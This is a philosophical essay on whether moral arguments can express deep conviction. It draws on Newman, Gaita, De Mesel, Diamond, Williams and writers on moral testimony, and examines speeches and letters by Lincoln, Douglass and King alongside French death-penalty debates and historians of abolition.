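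Better experiments could settle some of these points but probably not the main dispute. Suppose researchers found a man who gave ordinary answers to every moral question but was completely indifferent to the answers. Externalists would say that he makes moral judgements that do not move him. Internalists would say that he has only learned which acts other people call wrong, much as a man blind from birth can learn that ripe tomatoes are red. More evidence about his behaviour would not show who was right, because they disagree about what counts as making a moral judgement. Imagined cases have the same limitation. Svavarsdóttir stipulates that Patrick agrees he has an obligation, and an internalist will say that she has misdescribed him.

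The title question doesn't depend on whether internalists or externalists are right. If Martin is wholly unmoved, internalists will say he has not made a moral judgement, and externalists will say he has. But neither side has to say he has a deeply felt conviction, and he will not be expressing one when he repeats Rachels' argument to a friend.

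## Reflection on moral life: what makes a conclusion one's own

Martin can repeat Rachels' argument, answer objections to it and mean what he says, but the conclusion still doesn't seem to be his in the way it is Judith's. Several philosophers have tried to say what he is missing, mostly by describing ordinary moral life and trusting readers to recognise the description.

### Newman's two kinds of assent

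John Henry Newman, a Victorian theologian who left the Church of England to become a Catholic, wanted to understand how people come to hold beliefs they would live and die by. His *Grammar of Assent* (1870) distinguishes inferring, which is accepting a statement on condition that its premises are true, from assenting, which is accepting it without conditions. The chapter *Notional and Real Assent* then divides assent according to how a person grasps what they accept. People give notional assent to abstractions and real assent to what they grasp as a particular thing, usually through an image left by experience. Astronomers can prove that the stars are billions of miles away, but nobody can picture a billion miles, so our assent to the statement is notional.

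His moral examples come in *Real Assents*, a later part of the same chapter. He wrote that many people admitted the slave trade was wicked before they did anything about it, and that it took "tracts and speeches innumerable" to stir their imaginations. William Wilberforce, who had led the campaign in Parliament, also asked the Duke of Wellington to use his influence against duelling. Wellington, who fought a duel while prime minister, answered, "A relic of barbarism, Mr. Wilberforce," and Wilberforce got nothing more from him. Martin's verdict on his sandwich is much like Wellington's answer.

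Newman thought that inference alone seldom produces real assent, because inference works best on abstract terms and real assent on concrete things. Inferences are clearest of all when their terms are mere symbols, and he concluded that assent may be weakest where inference is clearest. In 1841 he had put it more strongly, writing that "no man will be a martyr for a conclusion". Line 1 of Rachels' argument, for example, has to cover musk, meat and every other cause of suffering, so "suffering" there can't refer only to one calf's. An argument about one calf would be easier to picture, but nothing would follow from it about Martin's chicken.

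The history of the slave trade supports only part of this. It suggests that people can accept a conclusion for years without acting on it. But the tracts and speeches that finally roused them were full of arguments, and Newman gave no reason to think that only the images in them had any effect.

Newman did not treat real assent as a mark of truth. He wrote that a vivid image may make someone's assent more intense but is not a reason for assenting. His example was the followers of Hume, who had watched nature behave regularly for so long that they refused even to consider evidence for a miracle. A follower of Hume could give the same warning to a Christian with a vivid image of the resurrection. Newman also admitted that real assents have produced fanatics and demagogues as well as saints. A woman who has found her hens torn apart by a fox may give real assent to "foxes are vermin", while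 her neighbour, who has watched fox cubs playing on his lawn, may give real assent to the claim that they are not.

Real assent doesn't lead to action by itself either. Newman thought that imagination gives people's hopes, fears and affections something to work on but doesn't create them. A philosopher can vividly imagine a general's glory without any wish to command an army. Real assent is also personal, since it depends on what someone has lived through or taken the trouble to dwell on. Judith can explain her premises to Martin in five minutes over lunch, but he hasn't spent a month thinking about the calves, as she has.

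### A problem that cannot be handed over

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita described a different way in which moral thought is personal. *How Morality Can Be Absent from Moral Arguments*, by Benjamin De Mesel, quotes his example of two climbers. If one of them can't work out the best route off the mountain, she can pass the problem to her partner, who may be better at it or may have kept his nerve. The problem was hers only by accident. But if she has to make a moral decision, she can't go to a professor of ethics on Friday evening, explain that she has a busy weekend, and ask for a solution by Monday morning.

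The request would be absurd even if she told the professor everything about her circumstances. De Mesel's explanation is that a person with a moral problem has a duty to think it through, so handing it over would be irresponsible even if the professor got the answer right.

Gaita also held that the conclusion of a moral argument must be *someone's* conclusion. A "blackboard conclusion", by contrast, seems inescapable while the argument is on the board, but the person who derived it cannot seriously assert it, or even wish to. Suppose a philosophy student reasons that nothing can make up for extreme suffering, that a painless end to all life would prevent any more of it, and that such an end would therefore be good. She can't find the faulty step, but she could not tell her pregnant sister, except as a joke, that it would be better if everybody died tonight. Gaita thought that such reasoning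 has "only the appearance of rigour".

If the student can't assert the conclusion because she doesn't believe it, she has grounds for rejecting a premise, and she should try to find out which. But people may be unable to assert a conclusion for worse reasons. A planter's son in 1750 who read a good argument against slavery might have been unable to state its conclusion at his father's table, or even to take it seriously himself, though the argument was not at fault. So someone who can't assert a conclusion has reason to look again at the premises, and also to ask what else might be stopping them.

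Martin's case is milder. He asserts that it seems wrong to buy factory-farmed meat, and he isn't pretending, but he does not "stand behind" his words, in Gaita's phrase. If Judith asked him what he was going to do about it, he would think she was changing the subject.

### Thin and thick arguments

De Mesel used these ideas to distinguish two senses of "moral argument". In the thin sense, a moral argument is any argument about a moral issue, such as whether killing is ever permissible. In the thick sense, it must also be able to help a person who actually has a moral problem. An argument that denies a moral certainty, such as the wrongness of killing the innocent, is merely thin in his view. So is one that lacks what he calls a participant attitude, offers no deeper understanding of the problem, or does not take into account that the problem is personal.

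The participant attitude comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted it with seeing people as things "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". If Sophie wants to persuade John to move his mother into a retirement home, De Mesel thinks she must treat both John and his mother as people to be reckoned with. She would fail to do this if she discussed his mother only as a drain on his time, or if she worked on John's guilt until he gave in.

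Stanley Cavell had made a related complaint, that Stevenson failed to see that some reasons are of the wrong kind. Judith would be giving Martin such a reason if she mentioned that the colleague he fancies is a vegetarian. De Mesel adds that a reason of the wrong kind can show a failure to see someone as a person. Judith's remark would be an example, because it would treat Martin as somebody to manage.

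The way a problem is stated can exclude some people before any argument begins. In one well-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife's life, and the story stipulates that he cannot talk to the druggist again. One girl said that he should go back and talk to the druggist. The philosopher Roy Sorensen compared her to the schoolboy who, told to let x be the number of sheep, asks, "But, Sir, what if x isn't the number of sheep?" Cora Diamond took the girl's side. In life, nobody stipulates the facts, and deciding how to describe a situation is often part of the moral problem. This is a fair point about the man with the sick wife, but it would not help someone who had already gone back to the druggist several times.

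De Mesel explains deeper understanding with a case that Wittgenstein discussed, of a man who believes he must either leave his wife or give up his cancer research. De Mesel calls him Billy and gives him a friend, Lynn, who cares about him and helps him look for other ways out. She then argues from premises to a conclusion about which he ought to do. Billy is dissatisfied, and would be whichever conclusion she reached. He wanted help seeing what it would mean to leave his wife or to abandon his work, but she treated his question as if she could look up the answer.

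Cavell's contrast between factual and moral claims applies here too. If someone identifies a bird in the garden as a goldfinch by its red head, and you point out that goldcrests have red heads too, they must find better evidence or withdraw the claim. They can't reply, "It's enough for me." But suppose a woman calls Barry untrustworthy because he missed an important talk with her, and a friend points out that his mother was ill. She may decide that this doesn't make him more trustworthy without being irrational or morally incompetent. She has to judge for herself how much the excuse counts.

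The last requirement concerns the speaker. Gaita observed that a scientist who is sick of science can still speak with authority about it, but that nobody would seek moral advice from someone they knew to be morally jaded. When we say that some people "have something to say" about how to live, we don't mean that they have information others lack. De Mesel concludes that Billy will waste his time if he consults a jaded professor of ethics, even if the professor's argument is valid.

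### Diamond on what argument leaves out

Diamond, an American philosopher and a vegetarian, thought that the best-known arguments for vegetarianism did not deserve to convince anyone. *Eating Meat and Eating People* (Diamond, 1978) replies to Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who argued that a being's claim to consideration depends on its having interests, as any animal capable of suffering and enjoyment does. We would not eat a human being whose brain damage left him with no more understanding than a pig, they said, so eating the pig is a prejudice much like racism.

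Diamond pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even people killed in car accidents, who might make excellent meat. Eating them would not involve killing anyone or overriding their wish to live, so our reason for not eating people can't just be that we respect their interests. A person, she wrote, "is not something to eat", and this is part of our idea of a person, as are naming babies and holding funerals for the dead. Singer and Regan compared eating animals to eating people but left this out. Their argument gives a vegetarian no reason to object to eating a cow killed by lightning. Diamond thought that readers sense the omission without being able to name it, and are right not to be convinced.

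Rachels can answer her more easily than Singer and Regan can. His argument is about the suffering on farms, and it doesn't depend on any likeness between eating a pig and eating a person. He could say there is nothing wrong with eating the cow.

Diamond thought that other kinds of writing might do better. One of her examples was a comic poem by Jane Legge, from a vegetarian magazine, about children who hear bedtime stories about ducks and pigs, eat ducks and pigs for dinner, and must "never pull the pussy's tail". Legge was writing for people who already feed the birds in winter, and she showed them how odd it is to do this and also eat animals, without arguing that anyone should care about animals. In a gentler poem, Walter de la Mare called a titmouse "this tiny son of life". Diamond took him to be seeing the bird as a fellow creature that shares our situation, which is not a fact of biology.

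She compared this to George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War. He had gone to Spain to shoot Fascists, but when he saw an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, he couldn't fire. Another soldier might have fired and still understood why Orwell didn't. Such an image can make a person hesitate without forcing them to any conclusion.

In 1982 Diamond returned to the subject in "Anything but Argument?", an essay prompted by Onora O'Neill's criticism of a book on animals by Stephen Clark. According to Miguens in *What some philosophers wouldn’t dream of counting as part as their job*, O'Neill complained that Clark asserted his view without arguing for it, and that his appeal to the heart could persuade only people who already leaned his way. Diamond replied that convincing someone may mean enlarging their moral imagination, and that it's a mistake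 to regard every way of doing this as less than rational. Dickens enlarged adults' moral imagination by getting them to see the world from a child's height. Diamond wrote that some authors find the root of morality in a capacity for "loving and respectful attention".

O'Neill was right that such writing doesn't work on everyone. Diamond admitted that her approach is useless with a person who has no sense of animals as fellow creatures. But she thought Singer's approach had the same limit. His reasons were supposed to hold for any rational being, even a Martian, but a Martian without sympathy would be unmoved by them. She held that we can condemn callousness without first finding reasons that would move the callous. Rachels also depended on his readers being appalled by what happened to the civet cats.

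A more serious worry is that custom shapes imagination. Diamond thought that we learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table "where WE eat THEM". In a slave society, children presumably learned what a slave was by watching who served dinner and who ate it. Diamond anticipated this objection. She said that a hard-headed slaveholder would have thought a neighbour who freed his slaves on his deathbed foolish, but one who freed his cows mad. So the slaveholder already recognised the slaves as human and was withholding part of the response that this recognition called for.

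That may be true, but it doesn't show that customs about animals are any sounder. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends moral individualism, Rachels' name for the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on the group it belongs to. McMahan denies that taking part in a distinctively human form of life is enough to give someone a higher moral status than any animal. On his view, that we give funerals to babies and not to puppies is a fact about us, and we still have to ask whether the difference is justified.

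Danièle Moyal-Sharrock, in *Cora Diamond and the Ethical Imagination* (2012), accused Diamond of wanting to replace moral philosophy with literature. Cordner and Gleeson (2016), in *Cora Diamond and the Moral Imagination*, reply that her complaint is about argument without imagination, and they cite her reading of Plato's *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friends have offered to get him out. As the philosopher William Frankena set out one of Socrates' arguments for staying, it went roughly like this:

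1. A person ought to obey his parents and teachers.
2. If Socrates escapes, he will be disobeying his parent and teacher.
3. Therefore, he ought not to escape.

Frankena treated line 2 as a statement of fact, but the parent and teacher it refers to is the city of Athens, which is not literally a parent. To assert line 2, Socrates had to see his whole life in the city in a new way, one his friends hadn't thought of. That premise took imagination, and the rest of the argument was ordinary logic.

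This example suggests more strongly than the others that an argument can express a deep conviction. Socrates was about to die for the conclusion, so he looks like an exception to what Newman said about martyrs. Newman might have replied that Socrates died for Athens as he saw it and not for line 3. The example also shows how little logic can do for people who don't share his vision of Athens. A friend who thinks of Athens as a gang of frightened jurors will reject line 2, and Socrates can't make him accept it by pointing out that the argument is valid.

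### One thought too many

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, thought that in some cases an argument can keep its conclusion from being a person's own. "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976) discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral philosophers look for a principle that permits him to save her. Williams replied that if the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

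Michael Smith had this passage in mind when he complained that externalists make good people out to be fetishists about morality. Kantians such as Barbara Herman and Marcia Baron have answered Williams that the husband need not think of the principle as he dives in. It limits what he is prepared to do, and would stop him if the only way to save his wife were to throw a child out of a lifeboat. This is persuasive about the moment of rescue, but Susan Wolf has argued that Williams's point extends beyond it, because a wife might also be sorry to learn that her husband had decided beforehand to save her only if morality allowed it.

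The example shows that a person can have a sound argument for what he did and still misdescribe himself by offering it as his reason. If a reporter asks the husband why he saved that woman and he replies that people have special obligations to their spouses, he has justified the rescue but hasn't expressed what he felt. But it matters that the example is about love. A juror who votes to acquit a man she dislikes *should* be thinking that nobody ought to go to prison without proof, and she may feel this very deeply. Her conviction is about the principle itself, so an argument from it would express her conviction well. Judith is somewhere between the two. The thought of the calf stops her at the butcher's window, but she has never met the calf, and she also objects to the treatment of others she will never picture.

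### Taking someone's word for it

One test of Newman's, Gaita's and Diamond's views is a person who adopts a moral conclusion without working it out. Martin might have given up meat because Judith told him it was wrong and he trusts her. Philosophers call this moral testimony. Nobody would object if he believed her that the ring road was closed, so relying on someone's word seems to raise a special problem in morality.

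Alison Hills used nearly the same example in 2009. Her character Eleanor likes eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now *know* that it is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding. Hills describes this as the abilities to follow an explanation of why something is wrong, to give one in your own words, and to draw the right conclusion in a new case that is similar but not identical. Eleanor, for example, would not know whether eating an oyster is also wrong.

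Robert Howell (2014) thinks the trouble is wider. He imagines "Google Morals", a service that always answers moral questions correctly. A person who relied on it would do the right thing, but her belief would be cut off from her feelings, her habits and the rest of her moral outlook. Virtue requires these to work together, so her reliance shows a lack of virtue and does little to remedy it. Guy Fletcher (2016) emphasises feeling. Mature moral judgement ordinarily goes with sentiments such as guilt and indignation, which are hard to acquire on somebody's say-so, just as it is hard to find a joke funny because a friend says it is.

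Martin's case at lunch helps to separate these explanations, because he hasn't relied on testimony. He followed the argument himself, can explain it, and could apply it to foie gras without help. By Hills's standard he understands that the meat is wrong, or comes close to it, but he still lacks something that Fletcher and Howell can both identify. Judith's six-year-old, who cries about the calves but can't say what is wrong with eating them, has the feeling without the understanding. It would be odd to say that either Martin or the child fully owns the conclusion. Understanding and feeling therefore seem to be separate requirements. Howell's account has the advantage of including both, though this makes it less informative about any particular case.

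Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that there is nothing generally wrong with moral testimony. People often ask their friends for moral advice, and nobody finds it odd. She suggested that the usual examples of deferring to others seem odd for other reasons. Some concern controversial questions, where it's hard to know whom to trust, and others concern things so obvious that an adult shouldn't need to be told. Deferring can also be the most responsible thing to do. Suppose a manager has to promote one of two candidates, one of whom is an old friend. She knows she can't judge fairly, so she asks a colleague which of them should get the job and does as he says.

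The manager has handed over a moral problem, which Gaita said could not be done. Gaita could reply that the manager kept the part that mattered, since she had to recognise her own bias and decide whose judgement to rely on. That seems right, but then thinking a problem through for oneself can include deciding not to answer it oneself. De Mesel says that Billy's wife would have good reason to be indignant if he planned to follow a professor's advice, whatever it was. She would have much less reason if he had gone to someone who knew them both because he feared that ambition was biasing his judgement.

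Newman sensibly wrote that one can say "I do not understand a proposition, but I accept it on authority" without sham. It is a sham to repeat the master's arguments as though one understood them, like a schoolboy who has learned his Euclid by heart. So the Martin who gives up meat on Judith's word can be honest if he says he is taking her word for it. He would misrepresent himself if he recited Rachels' seven lines, even if every line were true.

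### Whether it matters who is arguing

The obvious objection to De Mesel is that an argument's worth doesn't depend on who offers it or how they feel. Billy's wife gave up her own career for his, and he promised to stay. These facts matter as much when a bored professor points them out as they would if Lynn mentioned them in tears. Foot made much the same point about evidence when she denied that it is a sort of medicine.

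De Mesel accepts that a thin argument may be valid and its conclusion correct. He rejects such arguments on moral grounds, not logical ones, and says these grounds are available only to people with a certain understanding of morality. He doesn't think this makes the grounds arbitrary, since everyone relies on some understanding of morality, and a critic who says an argument lacks a moral attitude has to explain what that attitude is and why it is essential. He asks only for a minimum of thickness, and he thinks a good moral argument is both valid and reasonably thick.

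This answers the objection if De Mesel is only describing good advice. A valid argument can be a cruel or useless thing to say to a man whose marriage is ending, and we can criticise the person who says it. But De Mesel makes the stronger claim that a thin argument gives us no reason to do what it concludes we ought to do. That is hard to accept when the argument concerns harm to others. Neil, who raises pigs, could say with some justification that Martin presented Rachels' argument to him like a crossword puzzle. That might be a good reason to be annoyed with Martin, but it doesn't justify ignoring the pigs, because they suffer the same whoever mentions it.

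The requirement of a personal voice is also easy to abuse. People who don't like where an argument is going can nearly always accuse the speaker of being cold, glib or insincere. De Mesel could reply that they would have to show that the accusation is true. But even a true accusation is about the speaker, and they would still have to assess the premises.

All of these philosophers rely on readers recognising what they describe, and how much that proves depends on the claim. If most readers agree that it would be absurd to order a moral decision for Monday morning, this is good evidence that people distinguish moral problems from problems about routes. It is weaker evidence that they are right to do so, since many readers once found it equally natural that a wife should leave moral questions to her husband. Recognition helps least with claims about how often something happens, which include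 some of Newman's most quotable remarks. He wrote, for example, that to most people argument makes a point "only more doubtful, and considerably less impressive".

Newman called this a matter of fact and invited anybody to judge it from their own experience. Rachels said his own experience was the opposite, and that an argument had made him give up meat. But he couldn't know whether a plain description of the calves, without the argument, would have done the same.

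## Evidence from texts: how Lincoln, Douglass and King argued

Rachels mixed argument with description, and so does most of the moral writing that people still quote. Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC, treats both as parts of one skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* lists his three means of persuasion as the speaker's character, the listeners' emotions and the argument itself. Aristotle called each of these a *pistis*, a Greek word that also means trust or conviction, which is what a persuaded listener ends up with. In *On the Soul* he wrote that conviction requires having been persuaded and persuasion requires reason, which is why he thought other animals have no convictions.

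Early in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle complained about speakers who make jurors feel anger or pity, comparing this to bending a ruler before using it. Yet he spent much of the second book explaining how to do it. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because he thought emotions depend on judgements. Micheli (2008), in *Emotions as Objects of Argumentative Constructions*, uses Aristotle's definition of pity as an example. By that definition, people feel pity only if they think that someone is suffering, that the person does not deserve it, and that something similar could happen to them or their families. If a juror pities a widow whose barn has burned down, then learns that she set the fire for the insurance, the pity should disappear. A speaker who wants pity therefore has to give grounds for it, and an opponent can attack those grounds.

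### When an appeal to emotion is a fallacy

Textbooks often list the appeal to emotion as a fallacy. According to Micheli, Trudy Govier's objection is about relevance, because emotional language can leave an audience believing it has heard reasons when it has heard none. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, thought such appeals were not wrong in themselves but became fallacious when they worked against the purpose of the conversation. When people are deciding what to do, for example, an appeal is fallacious if it stops them asking what a plan will cost or whether there are alternatives. A charity may show donors a photograph of a flooded village, but it shouldn't use the photograph to make them ashamed of asking where the money goes.

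Micheli thinks Walton pays too much attention to the effects of an appeal and too little to the reasons in it. He agrees with Michael Gilbert that arguing about emotions is not inherently different from arguing about anything else. One of Micheli's examples comes from a televised debate in the 2007 French presidential election. Nicolas Sarkozy promised school places for disabled children. Ségolène Royal replied that as a minister he had cut measures that helped them, and that she was very angry. He said he didn't know why she had lost her temper. She answered that some anger is healthy because it corresponds to people's suffering. They were arguing about whether the facts warranted her anger, which is the kind of argument Hitchcock had in mind when he treated emotions as conclusions.

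An emotion can be warranted but irrelevant to the conclusion. Suppose a lawyer defending a man accused of burglary describes his client's miserable childhood. The jurors may be right to feel sorry for the man, and the judge may consider his childhood when sentencing him, but it is not evidence that he is innocent. A critic of an emotional appeal therefore has to check both whether the facts warrant the emotion and whether they support the conclusion.

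### Lincoln's conditional

In March 1864 three Kentuckians visited Abraham Lincoln to discuss the army's recruitment of slaves in their state. According to *If Slavery Is Not Wrong, Nothing Is Wrong*, a Library of Congress page, many people there resented that runaways could gain their freedom by enlisting. One of the visitors, the newspaper editor Albert Hodges, asked Lincoln to write down what he had told them. In *Letter to Albert G. Hodges*, Lincoln began by saying that he was naturally anti-slavery, then wrote, "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." He could not remember a time when he did not "so think, and feel", so if Aristotle was right that conviction requires having been persuaded, Lincoln did not remember being persuaded.

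His sentence about slavery is one premise of an argument whose other lines he left out:

1. If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong.
2. Something is wrong.
3. Therefore, slavery is wrong.

This is modus tollens, but it would not have persuaded a slaveholder. He could accept line 2 and reject line 1 by saying that slavery is permissible and stealing horses is not. The only support for line 1 is that slavery is obviously wrong, which the slaveholder disputed.

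Lincoln's sentence does express a conviction very well, though. People say "If he's telling the truth, I'm a Dutchman" to show how sure they are that he is lying, and any other obvious falsehood would work as the second half. Lincoln's second half is less arbitrary, because he means that if he were mistaken about slavery, he would have no reason to trust his judgement that anything else is wrong. He is arguing from a conviction, and he shows how strong it is by making his other moral judgements depend on it.

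The sentence also complicates what Geach's example seemed to show, that a speaker condemns nothing in an "if" line. Each half of Lincoln's sentence, taken alone, denies that something is wrong, but the whole condemns slavery as strongly as any exclamation could. The condemnation depends on line 2, because a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is wrong, could sincerely say Lincoln's words without condemning anything. Ordinary readers supply line 2 without noticing, draw the conclusion and take it to be Lincoln's.

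"So think, and feel," by contrast, reports a state of mind, and Lincoln went on to deny that it had settled his policy. He had sworn to preserve the Constitution, he wrote, and had done nothing as president merely because of his judgement and feeling about slavery. He freed and armed slaves because he thought the Union would otherwise lose the war, and doing so had added about 130,000 men to the army and navy. He invited any Union supporter who objected to write on one line that he was for putting down the rebellion by force, and on the next that he was for taking those men away. This argument does not depend on the premise that slavery is wrong, and it suited readers in a slave state. The argument that best expresses a person's conviction may be a poor way to persuade others.

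Lincoln had political reasons to present himself as a reluctant emancipator to Kentuckians and as a lifelong opponent of slavery to everybody else, so his report of his feelings is not conclusive. It is more credible because he had called slavery a "monstrous injustice" in a speech ten years earlier, although he was speaking as a politician then too.

### Douglass's refusal to argue

Frederick Douglass had escaped from slavery and become one of the best-known speakers in the United States. On 5 July 1852 he addressed the Ladies' Anti-Slavery Society of Rochester, New York, before a mostly white audience. In his speech, *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, he imagined a listener advising him to argue more and denounce less. He replied that there was nothing left to argue about, and that "scorching irony, not convincing argument" was needed at such a time.

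He was arguing as he said it. Must he prove that a slave is a man? Virginia, he pointed out, had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could be put to death, and only two of them carried the same penalty for a white man. Southern states punished people for teaching slaves to read. Nobody makes such laws about cattle. And must he prove that a man is entitled to liberty? His listeners had already declared it. The argument is roughly this:

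1. People make criminal laws only for those they take to be responsible human beings.
2. White Americans make criminal laws for slaves.
3. Therefore, white Americans take slaves to be responsible human beings.
4. White Americans have declared that all human beings are entitled to liberty.
5. Therefore, white Americans are committed to holding that slaves are entitled to liberty.

The conclusion is about what white Americans were committed to, and they could avoid it by rejecting the declaration in line 4. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina had done that in 1848, when he attacked the idea that all men are born free and equal, but few people at an Independence Day celebration would have agreed with him.

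Douglass did not contradict himself when he declined to argue that slavery is wrong but argued that his country already accepted principles that condemned it. He said that proving slavery wrong point by point would make him ridiculous and insult his audience. People who argue for a claim usually treat it as open to doubt, so a careful proof would have misrepresented how he felt, and his refusal expressed his conviction better. The husband in Bernard Williams's example has a similar difficulty if he cites a principle to explain why he rescued his wife.

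Even so, Douglass gave reasons while refusing to argue. He asked whether he had to argue that it is wrong to work men without wages, hunt them with dogs, sell them at auction and break up their families. The items on this list become factual premises if we turn them into statements. He didn't need to state the moral premise, that a system which does these things is wrong, because it is so obvious. He also said that every man knows slavery is wrong *for him*. If we add the premise that what is wrong for one man is wrong for any other in the same position, this becomes the argument that Hare used on the creditor 111 years later.

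Douglass drew some of his evidence from his own life. As a boy in Baltimore, he used to wake at midnight to the footsteps and cries of chained slaves on their way to the ships. It is hard to doubt that he felt what he expressed. But an anti-slavery society had invited him, so even enthusiastic applause would be weak evidence that the speech could change anyone's mind.

### King's definition and King's daughter

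In April 1963 police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King for leading a march against segregation. Eight white clergymen published a statement criticising the demonstrations. King (1963), in *Letter From a Birmingham Jail*, answered them on newspaper margins and scraps of paper, which supporters smuggled out. He expected them to ask how he could urge people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools while breaking other laws himself. His answer is close to a textbook argument:

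1. Any law that degrades human personality is unjust.
2. Segregation laws degrade human personality.
3. Therefore, segregation laws are unjust.
4. People have a moral responsibility to disobey unjust laws.
5. Therefore, people have a moral responsibility to disobey segregation laws.

King drew line 1 from the definition of a just law as one that agrees with the moral law, citing Thomas Aquinas in support. For line 2, he said that segregation gives one group a false sense of superiority and the other a false sense of inferiority.

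The argument is valid. The clergymen could have accepted line 3 and still rejected line 4, since people can fight an unjust law in the courts. King required anyone who broke such a law to do so openly and accept the penalty, which limits what line 4 permits but doesn't show that line 4 is true. Whether line 1 is true depends on what "degrades" means, because a means test for welfare can also humiliate people. Perhaps for this reason, King added a criterion that does not mention personality: a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority without being bound by it.

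"Degrades human personality" is abstract, and a white reader could agree to line 2 much as Wellington agreed that duelling was barbarous. But King had already described segregation in a sentence of about 300 words, which includes lynch mobs, nights spent in the car because no motel would take a black family, and signs reading "white" and "colored". In the same sentence, he has to explain to his six-year-old daughter why she can't go to an amusement park she has seen advertised on television. She cries, and he sees bitterness towards white people starting to distort her personality. When he writes some paragraphs later that segregation "distorts the soul and damages the personality", readers already have his daughter as an example.

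The sentence therefore gives evidence for line 2 and shows what that line's abstract words refer to. It passes Govier's test of relevance, because the same thing that distresses the reader makes the law unjust. It does not make the argument more valid, and one child is a small sample for a claim about a whole system of laws, though the Supreme Court had accepted in 1954 that segregated schools made black children feel inferior.

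The sentence also has a conclusion. Its opening clauses begin with "when", and the main clause comes at the end, where King tells his readers that they will now understand why black people find it hard to wait. The "when" clauses give reasons for that impatience, and readers have to wait through them to reach the conclusion. King uses "you" throughout, which puts the eight white clergymen he is addressing in the place of a black father.

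A novelist without children could have written the same sentence. The wording of a text can't prove that its author felt what it expresses, and King's going to jail is better evidence of his conviction than anything in his prose.

### Pity in the French parliament

Famous texts are a biased sample because people remember them partly for how well they are written. Parliamentary records also include mediocre speeches. Micheli's *Les usages du pathos dans les débats parlementaires français* compares four French debates on abolishing the death penalty, from 1791, 1848, 1908 and 1981.

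In 1791 and 1848, the deputies who wanted to keep the death penalty appealed mainly to fear, saying that murders would become more frequent and more terrible without it. They hardly mentioned victims. In 1908 their successors began to argue about pity. They accused the abolitionists of excessive and misplaced pity for murderers, and claimed pity for the victims as their own. One deputy, Georges Berry, asked whether a murdered guard had not suffered more than all the murderers they would ever see executed. He said his colleagues should have a little pity for those who are killed before feeling any for those who kill.

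If the guard did suffer more, that is a reason to pity him more, and Aristotle would have added that he didn't deserve to suffer. But it does not follow that France should execute anyone. A deputy could pity the guard deeply and still doubt that the guillotine would protect other guards. The Chamber kept the death penalty in 1908, and Micheli found that the abolitionists never answered the charge that they had no feeling for victims.

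In 1981 they did answer it. Florence d'Harcourt told the Assembly that she thought of the victims' mothers and could imagine her own despair if somebody took her child, but that justice must not be vengeful. She accepted that the emotion was warranted but denied that it justified the death penalty. Parliament abolished the penalty that autumn. We can't safely credit speeches like hers, because François Mitterrand, who opposed the penalty, had won the presidency in May and his party had won a majority in June. Micheli deliberately leaves aside whether the speeches moved anyone, and notes that some sociologists think such arguments have no real effect on how deputies vote.

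### Whether moral argument changes society

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, was equally sceptical about philosophers. Posner (1997), in *The Problematics of Moral and Legal Theory*, claimed that "academic moralism", his name for university moral theory, lacks both the logical force and the emotional power to change what people believe or do. He thought that "moral entrepreneurs" have this power but that professors are not among them. Leiter Reports' *A few introductory remarks on Posner’s Jurisprudence* (2004) quotes his later book, where he called academic moralism "helpless when intuitions clash or self-interest opposes, and otiose when they line up". He did allow it one use: like preaching, it "stiffens the backbone" of people who already agree (quoted in First Things' *The Limits of Theory*). Douglass's speech may have done that for the ladies of Rochester.

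As Leiter Reports points out, someone can doubt that moral theories change anything without doubting that moral ideas do. Posner's claim therefore isn't an objection to Douglass or King. But King doesn't fit Posner's division very neatly. He had a doctorate in theology, and his letter cites Martin Buber and Paul Tillich as well as Aquinas. Posner could reply that Buber's philosophy didn't bring anyone out to protest in Birmingham, and he may well be right.

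A more serious problem is that intuitions can also clash within one person. Rachels' typical reader condemns the perfume trade and eats meat. An argument that shows this reader the conflict is not superfluous, and it may have some effect. Leiter Reports supports Posner with what it calls armchair sociology, including the observations that few people read moral theory and that it bores many students. These are good reasons to expect moral theory to have little influence on society, but they don't show how it affects the people who do read it.

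Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has used the history of abolition to study what an argument needs, besides readers, to be effective. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which she discusses John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade, and he came to regard it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Anderson explains that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until a social movement challenges them.

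The timing of British abolition fits this fairly well. In 1748 Montesquieu ridiculed the case for enslaving Africans, and Quakers had begun condemning slavery even earlier. But the group that set out to end Britain's slave trade formed only in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces its formation largely to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Hundreds of thousands of people then signed petitions or stopped buying West Indian sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, soon after a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica.

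Anderson regards protest as more than pressure. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview, she says that slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were better off than free workers in the North. The best reply was that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. The people who ran away supplied the factual premise of this argument. Anderson thinks that right and wrong depend on which rules everyone could accept, so for her every escape was evidence that slavery was wrong. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the abstract of a talk by Anderson, adds that a change in a society's norms is more likely to be progress if it came about through a process that reduces bias.

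Anderson finds such bias even in the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. He held that the law violated the rights of both women and slaves. He wanted equality for women at once but proposed to free many slaves only after decades. Anderson takes this to show that good principles did not cure his bias. He may also have thought that slaveholders would never agree to anything faster, a reason she reports for the gradual schemes of the time.

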